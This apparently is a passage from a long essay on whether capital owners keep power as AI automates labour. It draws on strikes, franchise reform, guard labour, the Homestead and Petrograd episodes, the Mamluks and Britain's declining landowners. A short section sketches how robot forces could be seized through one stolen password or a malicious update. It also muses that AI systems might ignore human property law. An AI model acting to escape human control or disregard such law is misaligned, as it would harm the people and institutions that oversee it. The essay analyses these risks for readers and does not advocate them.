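The last workers in a nearly automated economy might be in a similar position to the men at K3. If only a few hundred engineers could repair chip-making machines, they would be extremely powerful as long as nobody could replace them or buy the chips elsewhere. Their power would also give owners a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

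### Disputes over automation in 2025 and 2026

Dockworkers can still halt trade by striking. About 45,000 of them shut ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, with automation as one of the main issues. The contract they ratified in February 2025 raised wages by about 62% over six years and barred fully automated equipment. Employers can bring in semi-automated cranes but must add workers alongside them. The contract expires in 2030, when port owners will face the question of automation again.

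In the summer of 2025, American video game performers ended a strike that had lasted almost a year. Their new contract requires studios to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of them. It also lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so that a studio can't use the replica to generate new material. This restores their power to withhold work from a studio that already has a replica of them. The right to suspend consent wouldn't help against a synthetic voice that isn't based on a particular person.

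In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's South Korean union declared that no humanoid robot could enter its workplaces without the union's agreement. Hyundai planned to use its Atlas robots first in the US state of Georgia, where the union represents nobody. Workers have less leverage over a company that can automate elsewhere, just as they have less over an oil company with a second source of supply.

### Votes as protection against revolution

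Workers also won political rights. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich men who controlled parliaments feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise to share their wealth, so they gave the vote to people who would probably tax them.

In a made-up example that follows their model, four-fifths of families are poor and one-fifth are rich. A democracy would tax all income at 40% and share the money equally. A revolution would destroy half the country's capital and divide the rest among the poor.

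| Yearly income | Poor family | Rich family |
|---|---|---|
| Rule by the rich, no sharing | 100 | 600 |
| Democracy | 140 | 440 |
| After a revolution | 125 | 0 |

The poor would rather have democracy than revolution, and revolution than the status quo. The rich could try to keep power by paying the poor 140 a year. But suppose a revolution is feasible only in one year out of ten, perhaps during a war or a slump. The poor know that the rich would stop paying once the danger passed. If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the offer is worth about as much to a poor family as a steady income of 108 a year. That is less than the 125 they would get from a revolution, so they revolt unless they get the vote.

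If a revolution were feasible in eight years out of ten, the same offer would be worth about 133, so the rich could keep power. A well-organised working class may therefore get benefits instead of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, with Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without becoming a real democracy.

Britain fits the argument fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first great reform bill in 1831, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The resulting act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000 in a country of about 24 million. A second act, passed in 1867 after riots in Hyde Park, raised it from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and a third doubled it in 1884.

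The Swing riots allow a more direct test. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) compares the elections of 1830 and 1831, held before and after the worst rioting, in 244 English constituencies. Pro-reform candidates gained more in constituencies with more riots within ten kilometres. By the paper's lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gain in seats. The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote to urban property owners but not to the farm labourers who had rioted.

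The evidence from inside Parliament is more mixed. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that urban violence influenced members' votes somewhat, but rural violence didn't. Peaceful campaigning was also important, and some members expected to benefit politically from reform.

The main objection to the revolution theory is that many rich people had good reasons to want more voters even without a threat of revolution. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that politicians could win a small electorate by handing out jobs and favours to the voters most likely to switch sides. The rest of the elite paid for these favours and got little back. With more voters, buying them individually becomes too expensive, so politicians compete by offering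 things that benefit everyone, such as sewers.

British cities badly needed sewers. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went to public health. But spending on poor relief and pensions fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the vote was a promise to redistribute.

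Lizzeri and Persico don't claim that fear played no part, and they accept that workers may have gained in less direct ways, since Parliament legalised strikes after the 1867 reform. Outside Britain, the theory may explain only a minority of cases. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined all democratisations since 1800 and found that theories in which rulers deliberately share power explain at most about a third. In the others, rulers made mistakes while trying to prevent democracy.

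Fear of unrest probably helped to win the vote in Britain, though it was only one of several causes. The power to threaten revolution is different from the power to strike, because it doesn't depend on being useful to employers. A revolution requires large numbers of angry people and a government that can't stop them.

### What owners got in return

Owners also benefited from their concessions, because workers with a union contract, a pension and a vote had less reason to question who owned the factory. In 1950 General Motors and the car workers' union signed a five-year agreement that *Fortune* magazine named the Treaty of Detroit. Workers got pensions, health insurance and regular pay rises, while GM got labour peace and kept control over what it made and how.

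Strikers usually demanded better terms, and when they won, the owners kept their property. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often workers would have taken the factories if owners had refused to concede anything. Friedrich Engels argued in 1873 that a general strike was unnecessary, because workers organised enough to hold one could already overthrow the state. Events in Russia in 1917 partly support his argument. Strikes in Petrograd began the revolution, but the tsar fell only after the garrison joined the strikers, and the large-scale seizure of factories came after the Bolsheviks had taken power.

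Under full automation, a strike would cost owners nothing, so they would have no economic reason to keep paying for labour peace. But people with no wages and no capital would have less reason to respect property rights, and owners depend on that respect.

One commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* doubted that democracy depends on workers being needed, since voters would keep their formal power even if labour's share of income fell to zero, and could use it to tax owners. If Lizzeri and Persico are right, some of the rich would also still want a broad electorate, because much of what they gained from it was better government. They would still benefit from public protection against diseases such as cholera even if they employed nobody.

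## The guards and soldiers who protect property

A deed protects a house only if people respect it or someone enforces it. If a tenant stops paying rent and refuses to leave, the landlord can get a court order, but a bailiff has to enforce it. If the neighbours block the door, the bailiff needs police, and if the whole town joins the neighbours, the police need soldiers. Most people respect property without being forced to, from habit or conviction or because they expect the police to come. When enough people stop, an owner keeps only what somebody is willing to defend by force. General Motors had a court order against the sit-down strikers at Flint, but couldn't enforce it without troops.

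### How many people do guard labour?

Jayadev and Bowles (2006), in *Guard labor*, made the best-known attempt to measure this work. Besides police, soldiers and private guards, they count supervisors who discipline employees. They even count unemployed people, excluding the number who are briefly between jobs, on the theory that fear of unemployment keeps employees obedient. By this measure, roughly one in four people in the American economy did guard labour in the early 2000s, about four times the share in 1890.

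The two economists later used a much narrower count, quoted in Carrigan's *Digital Capitalism and Guard Labour* (2016). The count covers private guards, police, the armed forces and their civilian staff, prison and court officials, and people who make weapons. In 2011 these groups totalled 5.2 million people, about 3.4% of the American labour force.

Supervisors account for much of the difference, and critics object to counting them. Econlib (2007) points out that if supervisors only helped owners take what workers produced, firms could profit by employing fewer of them, and workers could gain by becoming their own bosses. The economist Douglass North thought such people add value because they make property rights work, which makes production more efficient.

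Even the simpler figures have problems. Bowles and Jayadev published a chart in which countries with more "protective service" workers also had more inequality. According to a Quartz news article about the chart, this category includes firefighters and animal-control officers, and private security guards are only about a third of the American total. A rich country may also hire more casino security simply because more people can afford to gamble.

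The link with inequality also appears within the United States. *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) defines guard labour as jobs devoted to getting work out of other people. It finds that guard labour's share of the labour force rose from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017, and was higher in areas with more inequality and fewer union members.

Much of the guard labour in these broad counts exists to control workers. A factory without workers needs neither foremen nor the threat of unemployment to keep discipline, so full automation would eliminate that work even without robot guards. Owners would still need protection from thieves, crowds, rivals and foreign armies, which is mostly the job of the 3.4% who carry the weapons.

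### Homestead, 1892

The steelworks at Homestead, Pennsylvania, belonged to Andrew Carnegie's company and had a strong union. When the union's contract was about to expire, Carnegie's manager, Henry Clay Frick, put a fifteen-foot fence topped with barbed wire around the works and locked the workers out. He also hired 316 men from the Pinkerton detective agency. He paid them $5 a day, more than double the average Homestead wage, according to a history textbook from Macmillan.

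Frick needed private guards because the local authorities sided with the workers. The Battle of Homestead Foundation's *The Battle of Homestead Strike* describes the town as firmly under the workers' control. The town's burgess, or mayor, was a steelworker and union member.

The Pinkertons arrived by river before dawn on 6 July, on two barges. Thousands of people rushed to the bank to stop them landing. For about twelve hours the townspeople attacked the barges with rifles, a cannon and sticks of dynamite. When their water and ammunition ran low, the Pinkertons "voted to give themselves up", according to American Heritage's *1892 one hundred years ago*. By then about ten people had died.

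Pennsylvania's governor then sent 8,500 militiamen, who took control of the works without a battle. Their protection allowed Frick to bring in replacement workers. The union was running out of money by November, and most of its members never got their jobs back, according to the Digital Public Library of America's *The Homestead Strike*. Macmillan's *The American Promise* adds that the company cut wages and brought back the twelve-hour day.

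Some of the militiamen sympathised with the strikers. After an anarchist shot and wounded Frick, a private named W. L. Iams called for three cheers for the gunman. His officers hung him by the thumbs, shaved half his head and expelled him from the camp. They had reason to worry, because if the whole militia had felt as Iams did, Frick would have been no better protected than he was on 6 July.

### Petrograd, February 1917

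Petrograd, then the Russian capital, was short of bread after two and a half years of war. On 23 February by the Russian calendar (8 March in the West), women textile workers walked out and called on the metalworkers to join them. Within two days more than 200,000 people were on strike. Tsar Nicholas II telegraphed an order from army headquarters to end the disorder the next day.

On 26 February soldiers fired on the crowds and killed dozens of people. A training detachment of the Volynsky regiment did some of the shooting, and its sergeants agreed that night not to do it again. In the morning their men refused to march, killed their captain and went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments. By evening about 66,000 of the garrison's roughly 170,000 soldiers had mutinied. Nicholas abdicated three days later.

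An army can look loyal until the day it collapses, because each soldier's choice depends on what the others do. A soldier who mutinies alone will probably face a firing squad, but 66,000 mutineers are too many to shoot. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of chain reaction in 1978. Suppose a unit has 100 soldiers. One will refuse orders whatever happens, another will refuse once one soldier has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first refusal then leads the whole unit to refuse. But if the soldier who was waiting for one refusal waits for two instead, only the first soldier refuses, and no general could have told the two units apart beforehand.

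The mutiny also left landowners without the army's protection. Peasants had wrecked nearly 3,000 manor houses in 1905 and 1906, but most of the army stayed loyal and the landowners kept their land. In 1917 the new Provisional Government supported private property, and several of its ministers were rich industrialists. But within days its war minister complained that it had no real power, because the soldiers obeyed the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' delegates. When peasants began seizing estates, the government could find few troops to stop them, because most soldiers were peasants who wanted land themselves. Many landowners therefore lost their estates while they still held valid deeds, which the Bolsheviks abolished after taking power.

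### Egypt, 1250

Al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Egypt, tried to secure loyal soldiers by buying them. In 1239, before he won the throne, most of his free troops had deserted him, while his few slave soldiers, called mamluks from the Arabic for "owned", stayed. Dealers brought mamluks as boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea. The sultan's officers converted them to Islam, trained them to fight and usually freed them as adults. They had no relatives or land in Egypt, so they depended entirely on the sultan. He housed his best regiment, the Bahriyya, on an island in the Nile.

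In 1249 the French king Louis IX invaded Egypt, and al-Salih died during the war. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death while his commanders kept fighting. The Bahriyya stopped the French at Mansura in February 1250. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to claim the throne and began giving the best offices to followers he had brought with him. Chroniclers say he got drunk one night and cut the tops off candles with his sword, promising to do the same to the Bahriyya. A group of the Bahriyya killed him in May.

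The mamluks put Shajar al-Durr on the throne, and a few months later replaced her with one of their own officers, who married her. For several years they kept a child of the old dynasty as joint ruler, to make the change look lawful. Mamluks then ruled Egypt and collected the land revenues that paid its army until the Ottomans conquered the country in 1517.

Al-Salih's plan worked for as long as he lived. His son inherited the regiment but not its loyalty, and then gave it a good reason to turn against him. The soldiers in Petrograd stopped protecting owners, while those in Egypt were able to become the owners themselves because nobody else in the country had a comparable force.

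### How often do soldiers decide uprisings?

Homestead and Petrograd are famous partly because their endings were dramatic, so soldiers may decide the outcome less often than these cases suggest. Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. It counts a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. This happened in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

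They also report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, but the figure comes from a statistical model in which defections multiply the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a campaign has a 25% chance of success without defections, and we ignore partial successes, its odds are one to three. Multiplying them by 46 gives about 15 to one, or a 94% chance. Success is then nearly four times as likely, which is still a very large effect.

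Some of the link between defections and successful campaigns may not be causal, though, because soldiers sometimes defect when they can see that the government is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data can't establish causation. For violent campaigns, they found no statistically significant link between defections and success. Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections. They suggest that in many of the eastern European revolutions of 1989, for example, civilians and officials may have abandoned the government even though the security forces didn't.

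Political scientists now disagree about this evidence. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined the book that grew out of the article, Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They found misreported results and concluded that the data don't support a strong general advantage for peaceful campaigns. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrections in April 2026 and, in August, a reply whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong" (listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page). The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones. It doesn't overturn the link between defections and success, but it is a good reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

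Defection can also take several forms. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, find that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common in violent campaigns. An owner can lose either way, because a crowd can enter a factory if the guards merely stand aside.

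Rulers who guard against coups may make themselves more vulnerable to uprisings. They often split the army into rival forces, or choose commanders for loyalty, so that nobody can seize power as the mamluks did. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) finds that security forces are more likely to defect during an uprising when rulers have used many such methods.

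### What would change if the guards were machines?

Automated guards would protect owners from workers better than human guards ever have, because a crowd can't persuade a machine to change sides. Robots in place of the Volynsky regiment would have fired on the crowd on 27 February, as the regiment had the day before, and robots on the barges at Homestead wouldn't have voted to surrender. Granovetter's chain reaction couldn't start either, unless somebody had built the machines to copy one another's refusals.

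Owners might also need less force, because surveillance can stop a crowd from forming. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced unrest. He argues that elites who no longer feared revolt or needed workers would have little reason to support democracy or welfare.

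Soldiers and guards have protected owners from rulers as well as from workers. A ruler who wants to confiscate estates needs people willing to take them, and officers who own land or soldiers who dislike the ruler may refuse. Robots would obey an order to seize a factory just as they would obey an order to defend it. A dictator with machine soldiers and machine workers could do without capitalists, although Singularity Weblog treats them as one group and expects machine soldiers to keep "rich dictators and capitalists" in power.

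Machines would also make a takeover easier to organise. Suppose a rival wants to seize a port with 200 human guards and has to bribe 100 of them. If each guard he approaches has a 2% chance of reporting him, his chance of bribing all 100 without being reported is about 13%. If the port has 200 robots running the same software, he may need only one stolen password, or one engineer willing to send out a malicious update.

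Owners could require several people to approve any use of force, or buy robots from competing manufacturers so that no single company could turn them all against their owners. This is coup-proofing again, and it has a drawback, since a system that needs five approvals will respond slowly to an attack. Engineers could also build machines that refuse unlawful orders. That would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers used to provide, but owners would have to trust whoever wrote the rules and whoever could change them.

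Governments and manufacturers already disagree about who should set those rules. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on access for any lawful purpose.

A very rich owner could try to command the machines personally. Feudal lords did something similar. They specialised in fighting, as Carvalho notes, and protected the peasants who worked for them. A lord's knights could hold a castle against most of his neighbours, but a modern company has far fewer guards than an army has soldiers. Frick, for example, hired 316 men, while the governor sent 8,500. Most owners would depend on machines commanded by somebody else, usually a government but possibly a small group inside an AI company.

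### Drones, robot guards and data centres

Armed machines already do much of the killing in Ukraine. Ukraine's government said the country made more than two million drones in 2024, and officials have attributed well over half of Russian casualties to drones. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots.

Soldiers steered those robots from a distance, and most attack drones still need a pilot watching through a camera. Other people arm and repair the drones and find targets. Software is taking over parts of this work. In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar described systems that guide a drone through the last stretch of its flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. These systems raised the hit rate from 10–20% to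 around 70–80%. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit could fly a coordinated group of drones with three people instead of nine.

As long as a force needs some people, those people can refuse orders. Each refusal matters more in a smaller force, but a commander can also find enough loyal people more easily, and has fewer to watch and pay.

Robots that guard buildings are far less capable. In 2023 New York's police rented a wheeled robot called K5 for about $9 an hour to patrol the Times Square subway station. It had no weapons and couldn't climb stairs, and police officers accompanied it. The police withdrew it after a few months. The company Novva has used four-legged robots to patrol its data centre in Utah and check equipment. They can spot an intruder or an overheating server, but a person has to deal with the intruder. The United States still had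 about 1.2 million security guards in 2024.

Data centres also face threats that security guards cannot handle. In March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Fences, cameras and patrols help against burglars and protesters, but even one of the world's richest companies depends on a government's air defences, and the soldiers who operate them, for protection from such attacks.

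## How British landowners lost their dominance in the industrial age

By the 1930s, British landowners were no longer the country's richest or most powerful group, although nobody had seized their great estates during the Industrial Revolution. Courts upheld their deeds, troops put down rural riots, and landowners filled both houses of Parliament. Beren Millidge uses them as his main precedent for what AI could do to capital owners, because they lost their lead despite entering the industrial age with most of the capital and control of the government.

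Fewer than 5,000 landowners still held more than half of the land in 1880, according to figures from the historian David Cannadine cited in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008). Some were peers, with hereditary seats in the House of Lords, and the rest were gentry, landed families without a peerage. Few farmed much themselves. They lived on rent from tenant farmers, who hired the labourers.

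British landowners fell behind other owners of capital long before they began to get poorer. Until the late 1870s most landowners were getting richer, but the owners of other kinds of capital were getting richer faster.

### Richer but falling behind, 1700–1878

*Unequal English Wealth since 1670* (Lindert, 1986) estimates that land's share of household net worth fell from almost half in the late seventeenth century to 18% in the 1870s and less than 5% in the 1970s.

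Land became more valuable during most of this time. Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, as growing towns needed more food. The price of property also rose, from about 18 times its annual rent in the late seventeenth century to about 30 times by the middle of the nineteenth. But the rest of the economy grew faster, and agriculture's share of national income fell from about a third in 1801 to about a tenth in 1881.

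Lindert also used probate records, which value what people leave when they die, to estimate what different classes owned while alive. In 1740 men with landed titles and merchants had about the same average wealth. By 1810 the titled men had more than three times as much, perhaps because war had raised food prices and rents. By 1875 they had 16% less than the merchants, a group that includes financiers and industrialists. These figures leave out land and buildings, though, so a squire with fewer shares and less cash than a cotton merchant could still have been much richer overall. Merchants must have overtaken landowners in total wealth later than on this narrower measure.

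The historian W. D. Rubinstein counted 189 people who died between 1809 and 1858 with more than a million pounds, of whom 95% were landowners. Of the 273 he counted who died as millionaires between 1900 and 1939, only 7% were landowners. The two counts may not be fully comparable. A later directory by Rubinstein, reviewed in the London Review of Books, lists only nine people who died between 1809 and 1839 leaving a million pounds in personal assets, so the early count probably relies on estimated land values. Probate valuations didn't include land in family trusts until 1926, so the later count may omit some landed millionaires. But it would have to omit about 235 of them for landowners to have made up even half of the millionaires in that period.

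The wealth that landowners failed to capture went mostly to other rich people, and capital owners as a whole did extremely well while landowners fell behind. By Lindert's best estimate, the share of net worth held by the richest 1% of households rose from 44% in 1740 to 61% in 1875, though the margin of error is wide.

### The farm depression

From the late 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies to British ports. By 1894 wheat cost less than half what it had in 1877. Rents per acre fell by 27% between 1878 and 1910, and fell most in the wheat-growing east. This was an absolute decline, although rents in 1910 were still about twice their 1790 level.

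Land prices fell further than rents because buyers became less confident about the future. A farm rented for £100 a year in the 1870s might have sold for 30 times its rent, or £3,000. If the rent then fell to £73 and buyers would pay only 25 times that, the price would fall to £1,825, a loss of 39%.

Debt made the losses much worse. One observer claimed in 1847 that owners had mortgaged between half and two-thirds of English land. They had borrowed mainly to cover their spending, including marriage settlements and allowances for relatives. The interest they owed stayed the same whatever happened to wheat prices. For example, a family with a £50,000 mortgage at 4% on a £100,000 estate would owe £2,000 a year even if its income from the land fell.

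| Yearly income | Before the depression | After a 27% fall in rent |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | £3,000 | £2,190 |
| Mortgage interest | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for the family | £1,000 | £190 |

The family loses 81% of its income.

Many owners couldn't have sold their land in time even if they had foreseen the depression. Under a legal arrangement called a strict settlement, the head of the family received the rents for life but had to pass the estate on intact. The Settled Land Act of 1882 finally let him sell, on condition that trustees invested the money for the family.

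Landowners' seats in Parliament didn't protect them either. They had used Parliament to keep out foreign grain through the Corn Laws, but it repealed those laws in 1846. Germany introduced a grain tariff in 1879, but Britain, where most people now lived in towns and wanted cheap bread, kept importing grain freely. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws after rejecting a budget that included new taxes on land.

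### Death duties and the great land sales

Estate duty, which the government charged on what people left at death, is the tax most often blamed for ruining the aristocracy. Its top rate was 8% when it began in 1894 and reached 40% in 1919, 65% during the Second World War and 80% after it.

If an estate passes to a new heir every thirty years, a death duty of 8% costs about as much as an annual wealth tax of 0.3%. A duty of 40% is equivalent to 1.7% a year, and one of 80% to 5.2%. Land typically earned around 3%, so a well-run estate could cover the early duties from its income, while the later ones could have taken more than the land produced. Two deaths close together could also wreck a family's finances, because two charges of 40% leave only 36% of the estate.

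Many families avoided much of the death duties. The original law ignored gifts made more than a year before death, so a father could hand over the estate while he was alive. Governments later lengthened the period, but families could also use trusts and companies. Death duties also cannot explain why landowners were losing ground before 1894.

Between 1910 and 1921 landowners sold about 6 million acres, an area equal to nearly a fifth of England. Cannadine compared the scale of the transfer to the Norman Conquest and the dissolution of the monasteries. Historians still argue about the acreage, and Rothery notes in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* that John Beckett and Michael Turner have questioned it.

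Many of the sellers did well. During and just after the First World War, farm prices were high and the government guaranteed them, so sitting tenants were willing to buy. If the family in the example sold its estate for £100,000, repaid the mortgage and put the remaining £50,000 into government bonds at 5%, its income would rise from £1,000 to £2,500. The tenants who bought did worse, because the government ended the guarantees in 1921 and farm prices collapsed.

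Rothery's evidence suggests that the gentry adapted. He traced 250 landowners from Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935. They left an average of about £78,000 in personal wealth, and the totals held up through the depression and rose among those who died between 1910 and 1919. He attributes this to families moving out of land and into safer investments.

This is good evidence that the gentry weren't destitute, but weaker evidence that they stayed as rich as before. The figures omit land held under settlements. Among twelve landowners who died after 1926, when the records began to show both settled and personal wealth, 82% of the total was in settlements. A landowner who freed his estate from a settlement and sold it would look richer in these figures even if he wasn't. Prices also roughly doubled during the war, so the same sum bought much less.

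Other capital owners also lost wealth in the twentieth century. Piketty and Zucman (2013), in *Capital is Back*, estimate that Britain's national wealth fell from 719% of national income in 1910 to 208% in 1950. They attribute half of the fall to lower asset prices, 46% to insufficient saving and only 4% to wartime destruction. Probate records suggest that the personal wealth of hereditary peers began its lasting decline only between the wars, and then followed much the same path as other large fortunes. So although the farm depression cut landowners' incomes from the late 1870s, their largest losses of wealth probably came after 1918, when factory owners and financiers were losing wealth too.

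### Why landowners invested so little in industry

The landowners' relative decline is harder to explain than their losses in the depression. They were the richest group when industry began, and mines, canals and railways all needed land. Yet only 2.3% of the founders of large industrial firms between 1750 and 1850 came from the peerage and gentry, while 85% came from the middle class.

Doepke and Zilibotti think British landowners lost their dominance because of what families taught their children. In their model, parents can try to make a child more patient or better at enjoying leisure, and they choose whatever will suit the child's future income.

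Patience matters most to people who have to wait for their rewards. A craftsman earned little as an apprentice and much more as a master, while a farm labourer earned about the same all his life. The model scores a career as

(1 − B) × log(income when young) + B × log(income when old)

where B is patience, the weight a person puts on later life. Suppose a craftsman earns 1 when young and 2 when old, and a labourer earns 1.4 in both periods. The labourer's score is 0.34 whatever his patience. The craftsman's is 0.28 if B is 0.4, and 0.49 if B is 0.7. Craftsmen therefore have a reason to teach their children patience, and patient children have a reason to become craftsmen.

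A landowner's income, like a labourer's, stayed flat over his life, so his parents gained nothing by teaching him patience. He also had less reason to work than a craftsman, who earned nothing if he stopped. If an estate brings in 80% of its possible rent without supervision, an owner who works full time can raise his income by only a quarter. Landed parents therefore taught their children to hunt, ride and appreciate music.

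None of this made much difference until industry offered high returns to people who would save and work hard. In the model's simulation, anyone can invest in the new technology, including landowners with rent to spare, but only the craftsmen do, and they overtake the landowners. The craftsmen's grandchildren inherit a business, work less and acquire the landowners' tastes, so the family's wealth grows more slowly. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about a declining merchant family.

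Landowners bought few government bonds and little East India Company stock, even though they could own these without running a business. Between 1752 and 1849, no Cambridge graduate in one large sample went into business or banking, although most students came from landed families and younger sons had no estate to run. In a study of 1,149 British business leaders, third-generation owners built up wealth more slowly than founders.

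But the case is weaker than it first appears. The peerage and gentry supplied 2.3% of industrial founders, which is small relative to their enormous wealth but more than their share of the population, about 1.4%. Cambridge mainly trained clergymen, so a younger son who wanted to go into trade had little reason to study there. Owners who kept an asset that took 30 years to pay back its price don't seem especially impatient, although settlements prevented many of them from selling. Their borrowing for consumption is probably the best evidence for the model, because nothing forced them to do it.

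Land also gave its owners votes, status and a safe income that kept rising until 1878. Even a perfectly patient landowner might have seen three generations of rising rents and decided against investing in cotton mills, many of which went bankrupt. Social pressure may also have mattered, since a gentleman who went into trade risked losing his peers' respect. Doepke and Zilibotti reply that the taste for leisure spread to industrial families who had no aristocratic privileges to protect, but they admit that preferences and social norms are hard to tell apart.

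### The families that stayed rich

Some landowners got rich from industry without needing much patience or skill. English law gave them the coal under their fields, and mining companies paid them a royalty on every ton. Railway companies paid generously for strips of farmland. Most landowners leased their mines and ironworks to others for a regular payment. The second Marquess of Bute went further and built a dock at Cardiff, which opened in 1839 and helped make the town one of the world's great coal ports. By 1896 about a quarter of peers had become company directors, though many companies wanted them mainly for the prestige of their titles.

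City land was an even better asset. In 1677 Sir Thomas Grosvenor married the heiress to about 500 acres of meadow and marsh west of London, which his descendants developed into Mayfair and Belgravia. The family became Dukes of Westminster. The World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* of Rubinstein's *Men of Property* repeats an estimate of £4 billion for the duke's fortune around 1980. It also reports that the tenth Earl Fitzwilliam, from a family of coal owners, left £11.5 million in the 1970s. In the late nineteenth century the duke of the day was probably the richest man in Britain. In 2025 the *Sunday Times* put the duke's wealth at nearly £10 billion, which made the family far richer in absolute terms, but about a dozen fortunes in Britain were larger.

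Studies of surnames suggest that high status usually fades slowly. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, Clark and Cummins (2015) used rare surnames to trace families across five generations, with a sample of 18,869 people. They found that the elasticity of wealth between generations was 0.70 to 0.75. At 0.75, a group that starts with 100 times the average wealth will have about 32 times the average after one generation, 13 times after two and three times after five. At 0.5, it would be almost back to the average after five. In other work, Clark and Cummins found that the surnames of Norman conquerors were still slightly overrepresented at Oxford and Cambridge some 900 years later.

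These results are compatible with the fall of the landowners, because a family with three times the average wealth is comfortable but can't run the country. Clark and Cummins also selected surnames by the holders' wealth, regardless of its source, so their sample includes descendants of bankers and brewers as well as landowners.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

British history supports Millidge's claim that owning most of a country's capital doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. One of his five general reasons is that existing owners can fail to buy new forms of capital. But the people who overtook the landowners also owned capital, so the landowners' fall isn't evidence against the forecast that capital will take nearly all income. In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, the people who save most end up with most of the wealth, which is also part of Trammell and Patel's forecast.

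The newcomers also relied on the same laws as the landowners. A mill owner needed courts to enforce his own deeds and contracts, so he had little to gain from abolishing a duke's property rights. Many industrialists wanted to join the aristocracy, and their daughters' dowries paid for repairs to many aristocratic houses. If the newcomers this time are the human founders of AI companies, today's owners can probably expect similar treatment. But if they are AI systems that can enforce their own agreements, the British case is too reassuring, because such systems might have no use for human property law.

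Dependence on labour hurt the landowners in two ways. Farm workers could leave for the towns, which kept wages up while grain prices fell, leaving less money for rent. Workers also won the vote, and the governments they elected raised death duties. Full automation would remove the first problem and might weaken the second, so in this respect today's capital owners look safer than the landowners did. This advantage depends on their controlling the government, or at least staying on friendly terms with whoever does.

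Landowners had an unusually strong political position. They kept a majority in the House of Commons until about the 1880s, and most hereditary peers kept their seats in the Lords until 1999. Parliament gave them the Settled Land Acts and, from 1925, a lower rate of death duty on farmland. They could not keep grain protected from foreign competition, but they could slow their decline and influence its terms. Shareholders today have money and lobbyists but no reserved seats in a legislature. If they lost their wealth, they would have less political power left, and their decline could be steeper.

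The landowners' record is probably too pessimistic a guide to how well today's owners can adapt, because today's owners can spread their money much more easily. A landowner in 1800 often couldn't sell his estate and had few companies to invest in, while anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in several thousand firms in an afternoon. Today's owners also don't need to be hard-working or good at business if AI systems can manage their investments, although they can still ruin themselves by spending more than they earn.

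British landowners had more time to adapt than capital owners might have in an economy transformed by AI. The landowners' share of national wealth shrank over about two centuries, and more than thirty years passed between the start of the farm depression and the great land sales. A family could make a bad decision in one generation and correct it in the next. If AI makes the economy double in size every year or two, an owner who holds the wrong assets for a decade could see their share of wealth fall as much as the landowners' share did between the reigns of William III and Victoria.

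## How owners' share could shrink without any seizure

British landowners lost their economic lead even though the courts protected their property. Beren Millidge thinks today's capital owners could lose theirs just as peacefully, even if they own all capital when the AI transition begins. He expects new kinds of capital to appear and doubts that anyone can own a share in all of them. Some of the new wealth will go to newcomers, and in a fast-growing economy even a small fraction adds up. He also argues that managers have more power than investors, but that affects owners' control of their capital rather than their share of it.

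### Capital that doesn't exist yet

Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital, as industrialisation did with factories and railways. He suggests these could include computing power, AI systems and "ownership of minds", and thinks other kinds are very hard to predict.

Somebody who owns shopping centres can sell them and buy data centres, but they have to do it before other investors push up the price of data centres and give up on shopping centres. After that, the money from the sale can buy only a small piece of the new economy.

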